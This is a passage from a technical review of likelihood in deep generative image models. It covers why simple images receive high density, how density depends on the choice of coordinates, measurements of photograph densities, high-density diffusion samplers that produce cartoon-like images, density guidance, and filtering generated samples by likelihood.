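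*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) explains how an image can have high density even though the region around it has almost no probability. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues assume that images of a given kind lie close to a thin, curved surface in pixel space. The local dimension at an image is the number of independent directions in which it can change while staying on the surface. Simple images have a lower local dimension because they can vary in fewer ways.

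Their example is a mixture of two Gaussians in three dimensions. One is a flat sheet, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The other is a thread, with σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The thread receives a tiny share δ of the samples and the sheet receives the rest. The ratio of their peak densities is

density of thread / density of sheet ≈ δ · σ / ε

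If σ = 1, δ = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 10⁻⁹, the thread is 1,000 times as dense as the sheet but produces only one sample in a million. Each lost dimension multiplies the volume by ε/σ, so a region with very little probability can still have a very high density.

This difference in volume would explain why models give high density to images simpler than their training data but not to more complex ones. More complex images occupy a large volume, so a model that gave them high density would generate them. Simpler images occupy so little volume that a model can give them high density while assigning them almost no total probability.

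Lu and colleagues added faint noise to images of house numbers and scored them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. The noise raised the variance of pixel values only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, which corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 1.6 brightness levels. The house numbers had scored above CIFAR-10 images before the noise was added, but scored below them afterwards. Moving the images a short distance off a thin surface would have this effect. The result also counts against an explanation based on contrast alone, because the contrast of the house numbers barely changed and was still lower than that of CIFAR-10.

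Kamkari and colleagues tested their account by combining likelihood with an estimate of local dimension. For a flow, they counted the independent directions in which a small change to the noise vector noticeably changes the image. For a diffusion model, they added a little noise to the image many times and recorded the direction of the network's correction each time. These corrections lead back to the surface, so the remaining directions lie along it, and their number gives the local dimension. They classed an image as familiar only if its likelihood and local dimension were both high. The table gives the AUROC.

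| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Flow, likelihood only | Flow, both | Diffusion, likelihood only | Diffusion, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

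Local dimension makes up for most of likelihood's shortfall on house numbers and digits, but much less of it on faces. The combined scores also somewhat overstate performance, because they use the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, which nobody could choose without seeing the unfamiliar images.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the high likelihood of unfamiliar images to poor model fit. Kamkari and colleagues reject this explanation because a model can give such images a higher likelihood than its own samples, as their flow trained on clothing did with digits. The samples come from the model itself, so the gap must come from the shape of the model's distribution, not from a mismatch with the training data. But the two explanations overlap, since a thin region of high density around digits would still be an estimation error if the true distribution never produces digits. To explain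 why this region should contain digits in particular, Kamkari and colleagues rely on earlier findings that flows respond to correlations between neighbouring pixels.

### How density depends on the choice of coordinates

Volume depends on the units of measurement, and so does density. Suppose that f converts x into new coordinates without losing information. The density in the new coordinates is

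p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |det(∂f/∂x)|

Where f stretches space, the determinant is large and the density falls, because the same probability covers a larger volume.

Changing the scale used to measure brightness can reverse a likelihood ranking, even for a single pixel. A screen's light output is roughly the stored pixel value raised to the power 2.2, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that stored values v have density 2v, so that bright pixels are more likely. On the scale of light output, the density is 2v / (2.2 · v^1.2), or about 0.91 · v^−0.2, which is higher for darker pixels.

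| Stored value | Density of stored value | Light output | Density of light output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.07 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 1.80 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

The brighter pixel is three times as likely on one scale and less likely on the other, although both scales describe the same pixels. Converting to light output improves the score of a uniform dark image (v = 0.1) relative to a uniform bright one (v = 0.9) by 3.8 BPD, which is more than the 2.9 BPD gap between uniform grey and CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow.

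Le Lan and Dinh (2020) proved in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that, if a density is positive everywhere on its space, a change of coordinates can rank the points by density in practically any order, even if it alters only one coordinate. Another change makes the density uniform, so that all images are equally likely and every one belongs to the typical set. Even a perfect model has this problem, because the ranking depends on the coordinates as well as on the distribution.

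A normalizing flow is a change of coordinates from pixels to a noise vector. In the noise coordinates, the Gaussian calculation applies and samples have nearly equal density, so the large differences between images come mainly from the Jacobian determinant. Lu and colleagues found that Glow's ranking of CIFAR-10 images had a Spearman correlation of 0.9975 with the determinant term and only 0.588 with the density of the noise vector.

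Local dimension is more robust than density. A smooth change of coordinates can change the density along a curve by stretching it, but cannot turn the curve into a surface. Numerical estimates of local dimension are less reliable, because they depend on a threshold for which directions to ignore.

The probability of a discrete 8-bit image does not have this problem. Relabelling the 256 brightness levels changes how each image is encoded but not its probability, so a photograph of clear sky remains more probable than one of gravel. Le Lan and Dinh point out that the choice of categories still matters. If all images that look the same counted as one, the gravel photograph would gain the probability of a vast number of indistinguishable variants, while the sky photograph would gain that of far fewer.

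The most likely outcome can also be atypical when probabilities are discrete. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 3,072 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, which is about 10²¹⁶ times as probable as any particular sequence with 60% heads. In practice it will never occur, because there are so many more sequences with about 60% heads.

### Measuring the density of photographs

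The Gaussian shell is thin because a sample's coordinates are independent, so their variations average out. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly related, and *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* notes that it is hard to extend the typical set beyond simple cases like the Gaussian while keeping the samples as concentrated. Whether photographs have nearly equal densities therefore has to be measured.

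Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to estimate the density directly. Its inputs are a noisy image y and the variance t of the noise, and its output U(y, t) estimates the negative log-density of y among images with that much noise. This output is known as the energy. Training adjusts two slopes of U to match these quantities, averaged over the clean images x that could have produced y:

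slope with respect to the image: (y − x) / t

slope with respect to the noise variance: d/(2t) − ‖y − x‖²/(2t²)

Here d is the number of pixel values. Diffusion models learn the first slope, which shows how to remove noise. At a single noise level, this slope can be accurate wherever there are data without determining the relative density of two separate groups of images. With enough noise, the groups merge and their densities can be compared, and the slope with respect to t extends this comparison back to clean images. At the highest noise level, the distribution is close to a Gaussian of known entropy, which determines the remaining constant.

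On 64×64 colour ImageNet images, the network scored 3.36 BPD, close to VDM's 3.40 and worse than TarFlow's 2.99. Guth and colleagues warn that differences in image preparation and in the calculation can change such scores by 0.5 BPD or more. Their 3.36 is an estimate, not a bound, because training normalizes the density only approximately. The network's main advantage is speed. It scored 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while a standard diffusion network would have needed more than three hours.

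### Photographs do not have nearly equal densities

Guth and colleagues then scored the 50,000 ImageNet test images with a greyscale version of the network. Their log-densities spanned 11.4 BPD, so the most likely image was about 10¹⁴⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the least likely. Images of small objects on blank backgrounds scored highest, and images of dense textures scored lowest. Raising the contrast of an image lowered its likelihood, while changing its brightness had little effect.

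A Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, fitted these values well, with its long tail on the side of high likelihood. The fitted curve has a standard deviation of 1.35 BPD, or about 3,800 nats per image. The log-likelihood of samples from a standard Gaussian with the same 4,096 dimensions would have a standard deviation of 45 nats, about 85 times smaller.

Some of the range is an artefact of using a continuous density. According to the fitted curve, about 1% of the photographs score below 0 BPD, which is impossible for the probability of an 8-bit image. The density must spike around these photographs' exact pixel values. Even without the top and bottom 1%, the curve runs from about 0 to 6.4 BPD.

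Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, repeated the measurement on colour images. They again found a Gumbel shape, but with a second peak at high likelihood, made up of ImageNet's greyscale pictures. The three colour channels of a greyscale picture are identical, so it can vary in only a third as many directions as a colour one. When Zilberstein and colleagues used their model to fill in missing parts of images, the most likely completions were not necessarily the best looking or the closest to the original.

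The Gaussian picture therefore needs correcting, because photographs with extremely high densities do occur, about as often as their smaller volume allows. Guth and colleagues used a simple test distribution that behaves the same way. Half of its samples come from a Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions with standard deviation 1, and the other half from one with standard deviation 4. The samples form two shells, and the density on the inner shell is about 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰², times higher. Both shells are typical in that they contain the samples, but no narrow band of log-density includes them both. A photograph of a small object on a white background is like a point on the inner shell, in that its high likelihood does not make it abnormal.

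This distribution also shows that likelihood depends little on how common something is. Reducing the inner shell's share of the samples from 50% to 1% lowers its log-density by only 3.9 nats, while the log-densities of the two shells differ by 1,386 nats. Guth and colleagues estimate that the error in their ImageNet network's log-density is about 0.1 decibels per dimension, or 136 bits per image, which is much larger than the 10 bits a subject gains by being 1,000 times as common as another.

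Guth and colleagues also measured how local dimension varies between images. They added noise of variance t to an image and calculated

effective dimension = (average squared error after denoising) / t

Noise that moves the image off the surface of realistic images is easy to remove. Noise along the surface produces another plausible image, so it remains and adds about t to the error for each dimension of the surface. Over a wide range of noise levels, the estimated number of dimensions spanned almost the whole range from 0 to 4,096. The surface had few dimensions around likely images and nearly all 4,096 around unlikely ones. This contradicts the common assumption that all photographs lie on a surface of one low dimension.

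Guth and colleagues concluded that the total probability around likely and unlikely photographs is similar, because density and volume nearly cancel out. This limits what Kamkari and colleagues' account implies for real photographs, since a high density with a low local dimension does not always mean negligible probability. A photograph with a plain background can have both properties, just as an image the model would never generate can.

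### Whether the preference is an accident of training

The preference for simple images does not seem to depend on which photographs are in the training set, provided the set is large enough. Guth and colleagues split ImageNet in half and trained a separate network on images from each half. When each network was trained on 10 or 100 images, the two assigned very different log-densities to the same image. With 100,000 training images each, their log-densities were nearly identical for every image, although those of the most likely images took more data to converge.

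Chance differences between training sets therefore cannot explain the ranking. But the two networks had the same architecture, so they could share the same error. Guth and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not rule this out, and that their training method does not control the density far from real images. Lu and colleagues' comparison provides some evidence against a shared error, because the diffusion model from Guth and colleagues' work agreed closely with PixelCNN++, which has a different architecture.

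Lu and colleagues also checked whether the preference for simple images exists before training. Rankings from untrained versions of Image-GPT and PixelCNN++ had almost no correlation with those from the trained models (0.03 and 0.02), so in these models the preference develops during training. For Glow, the correlation was 0.48, which suggests that part of its preference comes from its architecture. When Lu and colleagues trained models on a single complex image, PixelCNN++ was an exception. Its correlation with the usual ranking fell to 0.13, and it favoured images with colours and textures similar to those of the training image. When they trained it on the most complex 10% of CIFAR-10 instead, the correlation was at least 0.91.

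## What the most likely images of a diffusion model look like

Guth and colleagues scored existing photographs, so they could not find out whether a model assigns a higher likelihood to some other kind of image than to any photograph. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for such images by steering a diffusion model's sampler towards high density. The images they found were far more likely than the model's ordinary samples and looked like blank canvases, cartoons or blurred photographs.

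### Tracking likelihood during generation

A diffusion sampler starts from pure static at time T and runs backwards to a finished image at time 0. At each moment the network estimates s, the slope of the log-density of noisy images, which gives the direction in which the noisy image x becomes more probable. A deterministic sampler follows

dx/dt = f·x − ½g²·s

where the noise schedule sets f and g. Because time runs backwards, the minus sign means that the image moves along s.

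This sampler is a continuous flow, so its log-density changes at the rate −div(dx/dt). The divergence measures how fast neighbouring images move apart. Computing it requires derivatives of the network's output, which roughly doubles the computation per step.

Other samplers add fresh noise at every step, which often gives better images. They follow

dx = (f·x − g²·s) dt + g·dW

where dW is the noise. There was no known way to track the likelihood of an image along such a random path until Karczewski and colleagues derived one:

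d log p = −(f·D + ½g²·‖s‖²) dt + g·s·dW

Here D is the number of pixel values. The sampler has already computed everything on the right-hand side, so finding the likelihood takes almost no extra computation.

With an imperfect network, this running total is too high on average and the ELBO is too low, so the average error of each is at most the average gap between them. To check the method, Karczewski and colleagues generated 512 images from each of two CIFAR-10 models, one trained on the likelihood bound and the other with Kingma and Gao's k = 2 weighting for image quality. For both models, the running total had a correlation of at least 0.996 with the log-density from the deterministic flow. Surprisingly, the model trained for image quality had the smaller gap.

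### How the high-density sampler works

Many different clean images could have produced a given noisy image, and the most likely of them is the peak of their distribution. Karczewski and colleagues derived an equation that leads from the noisy image to this peak if a smooth path exists. Such a path may not exist. In a one-dimensional example with three clusters, the peak jumps from one cluster to another as the noise falls.

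The exact equation also takes too much computation to use. Each step requires third derivatives of the log-density and the inverse of a D × D matrix. For CIFAR-10, a step takes at least 6,000 times as much computation as evaluating s, and for 256×256 images about 400,000 times as much.

If the data are Gaussian, the expensive term vanishes and leaves

dy/dt = f·y − g²·s

This is the stochastic sampler without its noise. The high-density sampler uses this noise-free equation for all data. It first runs an ordinary sampler from static down to a threshold time t, which gives a random noisy image, and then follows the equation to the end. The second stage finds the exact peak only for Gaussian data, and even then with a tiny error because the process stops just short of zero noise. For photographs, there may be even more likely images than the ones it finds.

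The noise-free equation moves the image along s twice as strongly as the deterministic sampler does. In the stochastic sampler, fresh noise balances this extra denoising, and later steps turn some of that noise into texture. Without the noise, the extra denoising removes detail without replacing it.

### Blank images, cartoons and blur

Karczewski and colleagues took noisy CIFAR-10 images at several noise levels and, at each level, generated 512 regular samples and one high-density image from the same noisy image. None of the regular samples was more likely, given the noisy image, than the high-density image.

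This result is less remarkable than it sounds, since no sample from a Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions would come near the peak either. But the peak of any Gaussian is only half a nat per dimension, or 0.72 BPD, above the average log-density of its samples, and the gaps in the table are much larger. The table shows the average BPD of ordinary samples and of high-density samples at two thresholds, given as fractions of T.

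| Model | Ordinary samples | High-density, lower threshold | High-density, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for likelihood | 4.17 | 2.65 (0.3) | 0.24 (0.7) |
| CIFAR-10, trained for image quality | 4.55 | 2.74 (0.3) | 0.46 (0.7) |
| ImageNet, 64×64 | 3.16 | −2.10 (0.0125) | −2.74 (0.05) |
| FFHQ faces, 256×256 | 1.01 | −4.01 (0.3) | −2.58 (0.5) |
| Churches, 256×256 | 0.77 | −1.15 (0.3) | −0.66 (0.5) |

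The largest gap on CIFAR-10 is 4.09 BPD, which makes the high-density images about 10³⁷⁸⁰ times as likely as ordinary samples. Some scores are negative because they are based on densities. The thresholds can't be compared between datasets because the models use different noise schedules.

The high-density CIFAR-10 images were blurry and had much less detail than regular samples. The pattern was clearer in models of larger images, where high thresholds gave blank images, moderate ones gave images that resembled cartoon drawings, and low ones gave blurry photographs. None of the training sets contained cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues also computed the averages of the possible clean images, and these looked different, so the cartoons were not simply averages.

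The order in which a diffusion model builds an image may explain the pattern. At a high threshold, the layout is still undecided, and the simplest way to finish the image is to leave it blank. At a moderate threshold, the main shapes are in place, and the sampler fills them with flat colour. At a low threshold, only the fine detail is undecided, and the sampler leaves it out, which makes the image blurry.

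*Understanding Likelihood in Diffusion Models*, a summary of this research on Karczewski's website, says that the researchers do not fully understand why the model gives such images a high density, and lists several possible reasons. Training corrects the network only on noisy versions of real images, so it could assign almost any density to cartoons. If that is the cause, their high density is an estimation error. The post also notes that detailed images far outnumber simple ones, which would lower the density of each detailed image even in a perfect model.

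Karczewski and colleagues found similar cartoons and blurry images with Stable Diffusion v2.1, even when they began every prompt with "A photo of". This model works on compressed codes of images, so the effect is not limited to models of raw pixels. But Stable Diffusion learned from a broad collection of web images that includes drawings, so this result is weaker evidence that a model can produce cartoons without having seen any in training.

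### Blur, likelihood and file size

Karczewski and colleagues also ran two tests on the face model without the high-density sampler. In one, they blurred test photographs from FFHQ-256 at seven strengths, from none to very strong, with 192 images at each. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more.

They then compared the likelihood of all 1,344 images with their information content, measured by PNG file size. The correlation was 97%, with smaller files having higher likelihoods. But only 192 of the images were unblurred, and blurring an image both shrinks its file and raises its likelihood. Mixing blur strengths therefore produces a high correlation even if file size and likelihood are only loosely related among sharp photographs. Lu and colleagues compared unaltered CIFAR-10 images and found a rank correlation of 0.76 for a diffusion model, which is a better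 guide to how likelihood ranks ordinary pictures.

The same team later measured the correlation between PNG size and negative log-density in EDM2, a diffusion model that generates 512×512 ImageNet images from compressed codes. The correlation peaked at 84% for moderately noisy codes rather than clean ones, where λ, the logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio, equals 1. An estimate of local dimension that Kamkari and colleagues had proposed as a measure of detail reached only 29%.

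### Controlling detail through density

If density varies with the amount of detail in an image, a sampler that controls density can make the image plainer or busier. Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) studied two ways to do this in *Devil is in the Details*.

The simpler way is to rescale the starting noise. Researchers noticed in 2021 that multiplying it by a number below 1 gives an image with the same content but less detail. This moves the starting vector towards the centre of its Gaussian, where the density is higher, but the finished image need not become more likely. Karczewski and colleagues derived a condition under which it does, called score alignment. The log-density of finished images must not fall in the direction in which a small step towards the centre changes the image. The condition held for 97% of starting vectors in a CIFAR-10 model and for all those tested in EDM2,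 but they also gave a counterexample in which it fails.

Rescaling does not let the user choose how likely the image will be. Density guidance, their other method, specifies the rate b at which the log-density should change and makes the smallest alteration to the sampler that achieves it. If u is the original dx/dt, the altered version is

dx/dt = u + [(div u + b) / ‖s‖²] · s

Choosing b = −div u gives back the original sampler. Extreme values of b push the noisy image into regions where the network's predictions are unreliable.

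One safe choice is to keep the image at the same quantile of log-density throughout, such as the top 1% at every noise level. That requires knowing the distribution of log-densities for every class or text prompt, and these differ a lot. In ImageNet, for example, images of foxes and images of whistles have clearly different likelihoods. Karczewski and colleagues avoided this by using the quantity

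σ²·(div s + ‖s‖²) / √(2D)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. They found that it closely follows a standard normal distribution for noisy images, which gives a reasonable size for the change in log-density without any measurements for the particular prompt. With this choice the costly divergence cancels out of the sampler, leaving

dx/dt = f·x − ½g²·η·s

η = 1 + √(2D)·Φ⁻¹(q) / ‖σ·s‖²

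Φ⁻¹ converts the chosen quantile q into a number of standard deviations. At q = 0.5, η is 1 and nothing changes. A higher q raises the density and makes the image smoother, while a lower q reduces the density and adds detail. The sampler already computes s, so the method requires no extra computation.

This changes each step only slightly. The vector σ·s is the predicted noise with its sign reversed, and at high noise levels its squared length is close to D. For a 32×32 colour image and q = 0.99, η is therefore about 1.06. The high-density sampler is equivalent to using η = 2 below its threshold, which helps explain why it produces cartoons while density guidance produces slightly plainer photographs.

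Karczewski and colleagues tested density guidance on EDM2 and Stable Diffusion v2.1, applying it only until λ reached 1. Starting from the same noise, a lower q gave images with more texture and small features. The results looked much like those from rescaling the starting noise. A stochastic version adds noise only at right angles to s, so that it does not disturb the planned change in density. Noise added early changed the composition, while noise added later changed only smaller features. The level of detail stayed the same in both cases.

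They conclude that the method controls detail without reducing quality, but support this with example images. Measuring FID, precision and recall at a range of q values would be a stronger test, as would asking people which images look real.

### Reduced temperature in normalizing flows

Users of normalizing flows had been rescaling the starting noise for years, a practice called reduced-temperature sampling. They multiply the standard deviation of the noise by a temperature below 1 before running the flow. *Glow* (Kingma and Dhariwal, 2018) showed faces generated at a temperature of 0.7. *MaCow* (2019), which introduced another flow, found that lower temperatures often gave better samples and used 0.7 for faces and 0.9 for a set of scenes.

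A temperature of 0.7 is a much larger change than those in the diffusion experiments. For a 32×32 colour image it reduces the typical length of the noise vector from 55 to 39. The log-density of the noise vector rises by

½ · (1 − 0.7²) · 3,072 ≈ 783 nats

which is 0.37 BPD, or about 20 standard deviations. At normal temperature the flow would practically never draw such a vector. When Karczewski and colleagues rescaled the noise for EDM2, they kept its length between the 0.1% and 99.9% quantiles.

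Lowering the temperature raises the log-density of the noise vector. In a flow whose layers only shift pixel values, the image's log-density rises by the same amount. In most versions of Glow, the layers also stretch space by an amount that differs between images, so the determinant changes too and the effect on the image's likelihood varies.

Favouring higher density improves a flow's samples, even if it means less detail. *Full-Glow* (2020) explains that likelihood-based models tend to overestimate how much images vary and so occasionally generate implausible ones. A lower temperature concentrates the samples in a core region where this happens less. The best temperature in its tests was about 0.8, judged by how well a separate network could recognize the intended content. Lowering the temperature further would eventually remove more variety than errors.

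FID can hide the benefit of lowering the temperature because it also penalizes the loss of variety. *Variational Autoencoders with Normalizing Flow Decoders* (2020) points this out and works around it by using a variational autoencoder to determine the image's content and a Glow layer to sharpen it. Lowering the temperature only in the Glow layer preserves most of the variety.

### Whether guidance works by removing outliers

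Karczewski and colleagues began their search for high-density images in response to an explanation of guidance by Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding a Diffusion Model with a Bad Version of Itself*. Ordinary guidance, known as classifier-free guidance, combines two predictions of the clean image. One, D₁, comes from a network that knows the intended subject, and the other, D₀, usually comes from the same network without that information. The sampler uses

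w·D₁ + (1 − w)·D₀

with w above 1, which exaggerates the difference between them. In terms of the slopes, it follows s₁ + (w − 1)·(s₁ − s₀). The extra term pushes the image towards a higher ratio p₁/p₀ between the densities of the two models.

Guidance pushes images towards the intended subject, which explains why they match their prompts better, but not why they look better. Karras and colleagues attribute this improvement in quality to the removal of outliers. They argue that the training objective of diffusion models, like maximum likelihood, leads a network of limited capacity to spread its probability too widely. When they trained a small diffusion model on a two-dimensional distribution shaped like a branching fractal, it placed many samples outside the branches. In an image model, such samples would correspond to broken or unrealistic pictures.

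The model that isn't given a class label has the harder task of covering every class at once, so it fits the data less closely and spreads its probability even more widely. The FID of EDM2-S, the small version of EDM2, worsens from 2.56 with class labels to 11.67 without them. Because of the wider spread, the ratio p₁/p₀ tends to fall with distance from the data, and increasing this ratio pulls outliers back.

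If this is right, guidance should also work when both models are given the subject, as long as one of them is worse. Karras and colleagues guided EDM2-S with a smaller network given one sixteenth of the training, and called the method autoguidance. The table shows their results on 512×512 ImageNet images, with the settings tuned separately for each score.

| Guidance | FID | Fréchet distance with DINOv2 features |
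|---|---|---|
| None | 2.56 | 68.64 |
| Classifier-free | 2.23 | 52.32 |
| Classifier-free, at some noise levels only | 1.68 | 46.25 |
| Autoguidance | 1.34 | 36.67 |

Autoguidance also improved the model that uses no class labels, lowering its FID from 11.67 to 3.86. Classifier-free guidance does not work on this model because there is no class label to emphasize.

In a further test, they deliberately damaged a good model. Adding 5% dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, raised the FID from 2.56 to 4.98. Guiding the damaged model with a copy that had 10% dropout brought the FID back to 2.55. Adding extra noise to the network's input raised the FID to 3.96, and guidance from a copy with twice as much extra noise restored it to 2.56. But when one model had dropout and the other had extra input noise, guidance did not help. For guidance to work, the weaker model has to make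 the same kind of errors as the main one, only larger.

These experiments are good evidence that guidance corrects errors the two models share. Karczewski and colleagues describe the outliers it removes as samples with low likelihood, but the experiments do not show that these images have a low per-image likelihood, because guidance raises a ratio of two likelihoods. A photograph of gravel is much less likely than one of clear sky under both models, so much of that difference cancels out of the ratio.

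Karras and colleagues also tried raising the density directly, by multiplying s by the same factor above 1 everywhere. In the fractal example, the samples gathered in the densest regions and left the outer branches empty. In images, they report that it reduces variety, oversimplifies detail and makes textures monotonous. This is nearly the same as density guidance with η above 1, which also adjusts η to the image and the noise level. The two groups therefore agree that pushing a diffusion model towards higher density simplifies its images.

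*Self-Guidance* (2024) supports the outlier explanation. Its method compares the same model's predictions at two noise levels, so it needs no second network. On points arranged in a double swirl, the method removed samples that lay off the swirls, and stronger guidance removed more of them.

*Momentum Guidance* (Liao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) instead observes that unguided images often look diffuse, with blurry textures and little fine detail. When many details are plausible, a network may predict something close to their average, which smooths them away. Samples with this fault would tend to have a high likelihood, so correcting it would mean lowering their likelihood. A model could produce both broken samples and overly smooth ones. Comparing the likelihoods of images generated with and without guidance from the same starting noise would help to show which fault guidance corrects more often.

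### Whether to avoid both ends of the density range

Karczewski and colleagues conclude that a sampler should avoid regions of both the highest and the lowest density to generate good images. An ordinary sampler needs no change to avoid the highest densities, because in practice its samples never reach them. The advice matters for methods that deliberately raise density, such as lengthening s or searching for the most likely image that fits some constraint. In Zilberstein and colleagues' work on damaged pictures, for example, the most likely completions were not always the best looking.

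Low-density images are harder to deal with because they can include both broken images and flawless photographs of dense texture, which were the least likely images in Guth and colleagues' test set. Avoiding low density would remove detailed pictures along with faulty ones. A strict upper limit on density would also exclude real photographs of small objects on plain backgrounds. The right adjustment depends on what is wrong with the model. Flows that spread their probability too widely benefit from a lower temperature, while a model whose textures are too smooth may need to sample images of lower density.

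Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022), in *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, deliberately generated images from low-density regions and got good ones, but they defined density differently. They had considered using the diffusion model's own likelihood estimates and rejected them because they disagreed with several common measures of density and with human judgement. Instead they took the features that a classifier computes from each image, fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class, and calculated

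hardness = ½ [ (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + ln det Σ + k·ln 2π ]

where z is the image's feature vector, k is its length, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance for the class. This is the negative log-density of the features. A high value means that the image is unusual for its class, not that its pixels are hard to predict.

Sehwag and colleagues' sampler pushes the image away from the centre of its class at every denoising step. A weak push worked well, but a strong one gave poor images, because unrecognizable pictures are also far from the centre. So they added a push from a second classifier, trained to tell real images from generated ones. Strengthening this push raised precision. With the two pushes in balance, the sampler produced convincing but unusual examples of ImageNet classes. These images lay in sparser regions of feature space, according to two measures based on distances to neighbouring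 images. The researchers found no sign that the model had copied rare training images.

In their paper on density guidance, Karczewski and colleagues cite this work for the observation that less likely images have richer texture. But the cited work's main results concern the density of features, which can be low for an image with very little texture. For example, a tiger beetle on a plain white background could have a high likelihood as an arrangement of pixels and still be an unusual picture of a tiger beetle.

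## What happens when generated images are selected by likelihood

A simple way to test whether per-image likelihood measures quality is to generate many images, discard the least likely and check whether the rest are better. The remaining images are all ordinary samples, unlike the cartoons produced by the high-density sampler of Karczewski and colleagues, which the model would never generate by itself. Jazbec and colleagues tried this test in 2025, and the images they kept had a worse FID than a random selection.

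### Discarding the least likely sixth

Jazbec and colleagues used ADM, a diffusion model that Dhariwal and Nichol released in 2021, in the version trained on 128×128 ImageNet images. ADM generates images of a requested class, so the researchers picked one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random for each of 12,000 images. They calculated each image's BPD with the code released alongside ADM and kept the 10,000 most likely images. They then compared the FID, precision and recall of these images with those of 10,000 images picked at random. The table gives averages and standard deviations over three runs, with precision and recall as percentages.

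| Images kept | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10,000 | 11.31 ± 0.07 | 58.90 ± 0.36 | 70.68 ± 0.38 |
| Most likely 10,000 | 11.86 ± 0.003 | 58.23 ± 0.02 | 70.45 ± 0.02 |

All three scores were worse with the filter than without it.

When Jazbec and colleagues ranked generated images by likelihood, the 25 most likely were mostly simple, with clean backgrounds, but they were not reliably better made. The researchers concluded that a diffusion model's own likelihood is not useful for filtering out poor samples.

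### How strong the evidence is

Only the change in FID is clearly more than chance. The increase of 0.55 is about eight times the standard deviation of the random selections. The drop in precision is less than two standard deviations, and the drop in recall is less than one. A rough t-test on the three runs gives p-values of about 0.005 for FID, 0.08 for precision and 0.4 for recall. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the filter made no difference.)

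The likelihood filter's results varied oddly little between runs. Its FID varied by 0.003, while the FIDs of the other filters that Jazbec and colleagues tried on ADM varied by 0.02 to 0.08. The FIDs of three fresh sets of 12,000 images would almost certainly vary by more than 0.003. Perhaps the three runs scored the same images and differed only in the random noise used to calculate BPD. If so, the likelihood result comes from one set of images. The FID gap would still be nearly seven times the spread expected from chance, but the precision gap would be only 1.6 times the spread expected for precision.

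Filtering can worsen FID without making the pictures worse. In *Flow Matching with Uncertainty Quantification and Guidance*, Lao Beyer and Karaman (2026) filtered CIFAR-10 samples with a different score. Precision rose, but FID got worse because the filter also removed variety. The likelihood filter, by contrast, did not raise precision.

Precision also gives a rough estimate of how realistic the discarded images were. Before filtering, it was 58.90%, so about 7,068 of the 12,000 images were in the region of feature space occupied by real ones. The filter kept 5,823 of these and discarded the other 1,245. They therefore made up 62% of the 2,000 discarded images, compared with 58% of the 10,000 kept. By this measure, the least likely images were at least as realistic as the rest.

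The experiment covers one model, one dataset and one cut-off. The filter removed only a sixth of the images, so the experiment mainly shows that the least likely samples were not the worst ones. Keeping only the most likely tenth would probably leave very plain pictures and worsen FID and recall more, but Jazbec and colleagues did not report such a test. They also did not ask people to rate the kept and discarded images, which would be the best check on whether the filter made the pictures worse.

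### Why the filter can make a set of images worse

A detailed image takes more bits to encode than a plain one, whatever its quality. The least likely sixth should therefore include many detailed, well-made images, which is consistent with the calculation from precision. A plain image with an obvious flaw will probably pass the filter, since the flaw adds few bits. Jazbec and colleagues show that simpler images rank as more likely, but they do not count how many good images the filter removed or how many flawed ones it kept.

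The filter probably also changes the mix of subjects in the images. Typical likelihoods differ between ImageNet classes, so highly textured classes should lose disproportionately many images. Jazbec and colleagues showed such a shift for their own score but did not repeat the analysis for likelihood. They found that the average score differed greatly between classes, and they attributed a loss of recall to the resulting change in the class mix.

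A shift in the class mix can change FID enough to matter here. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues sorted real and generated images by the class to which Inception gave the highest probability. They then selected generated images so that each class appeared as often as it did among the real ones. This lowered FID by 8% to 11% on five datasets. The same distance computed from CLIP features fell by no more than about 2%, so the pictures had hardly improved. The likelihood filter raised FID by 5%, and a shift in the class mix could account for the whole increase.

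Researchers could separate the explanations by repeating the experiment with exactly 12 generated images of every class and discarding the two least likely in each, which would keep the mix of requested classes fixed. If FID still got worse, the cause would have to be a change within the classes, such as the loss of pictures with cluttered backgrounds. Real ImageNet photographs often have such backgrounds, so losing them would make the generated set less like the real one even if every remaining picture looked good.

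### Filters based on other scores

Jazbec and colleagues compared likelihood with five other scores. Three measure how uncertain the model is about an image, and two measure how close the image is to real photographs.

*BayesDiff* (2023) estimates uncertainty pixel by pixel. It treats the weights in the network's last layer as uncertain, with a Gaussian distribution that is centred on their trained values and is wide for weights that the training data barely constrain. The method draws new weights at every denoising step and tracks how the resulting variation accumulates in the pixels. *BayesDiff* discarded images whose uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the average, about 16% of them, close to the sixth that Jazbec and colleagues discarded.

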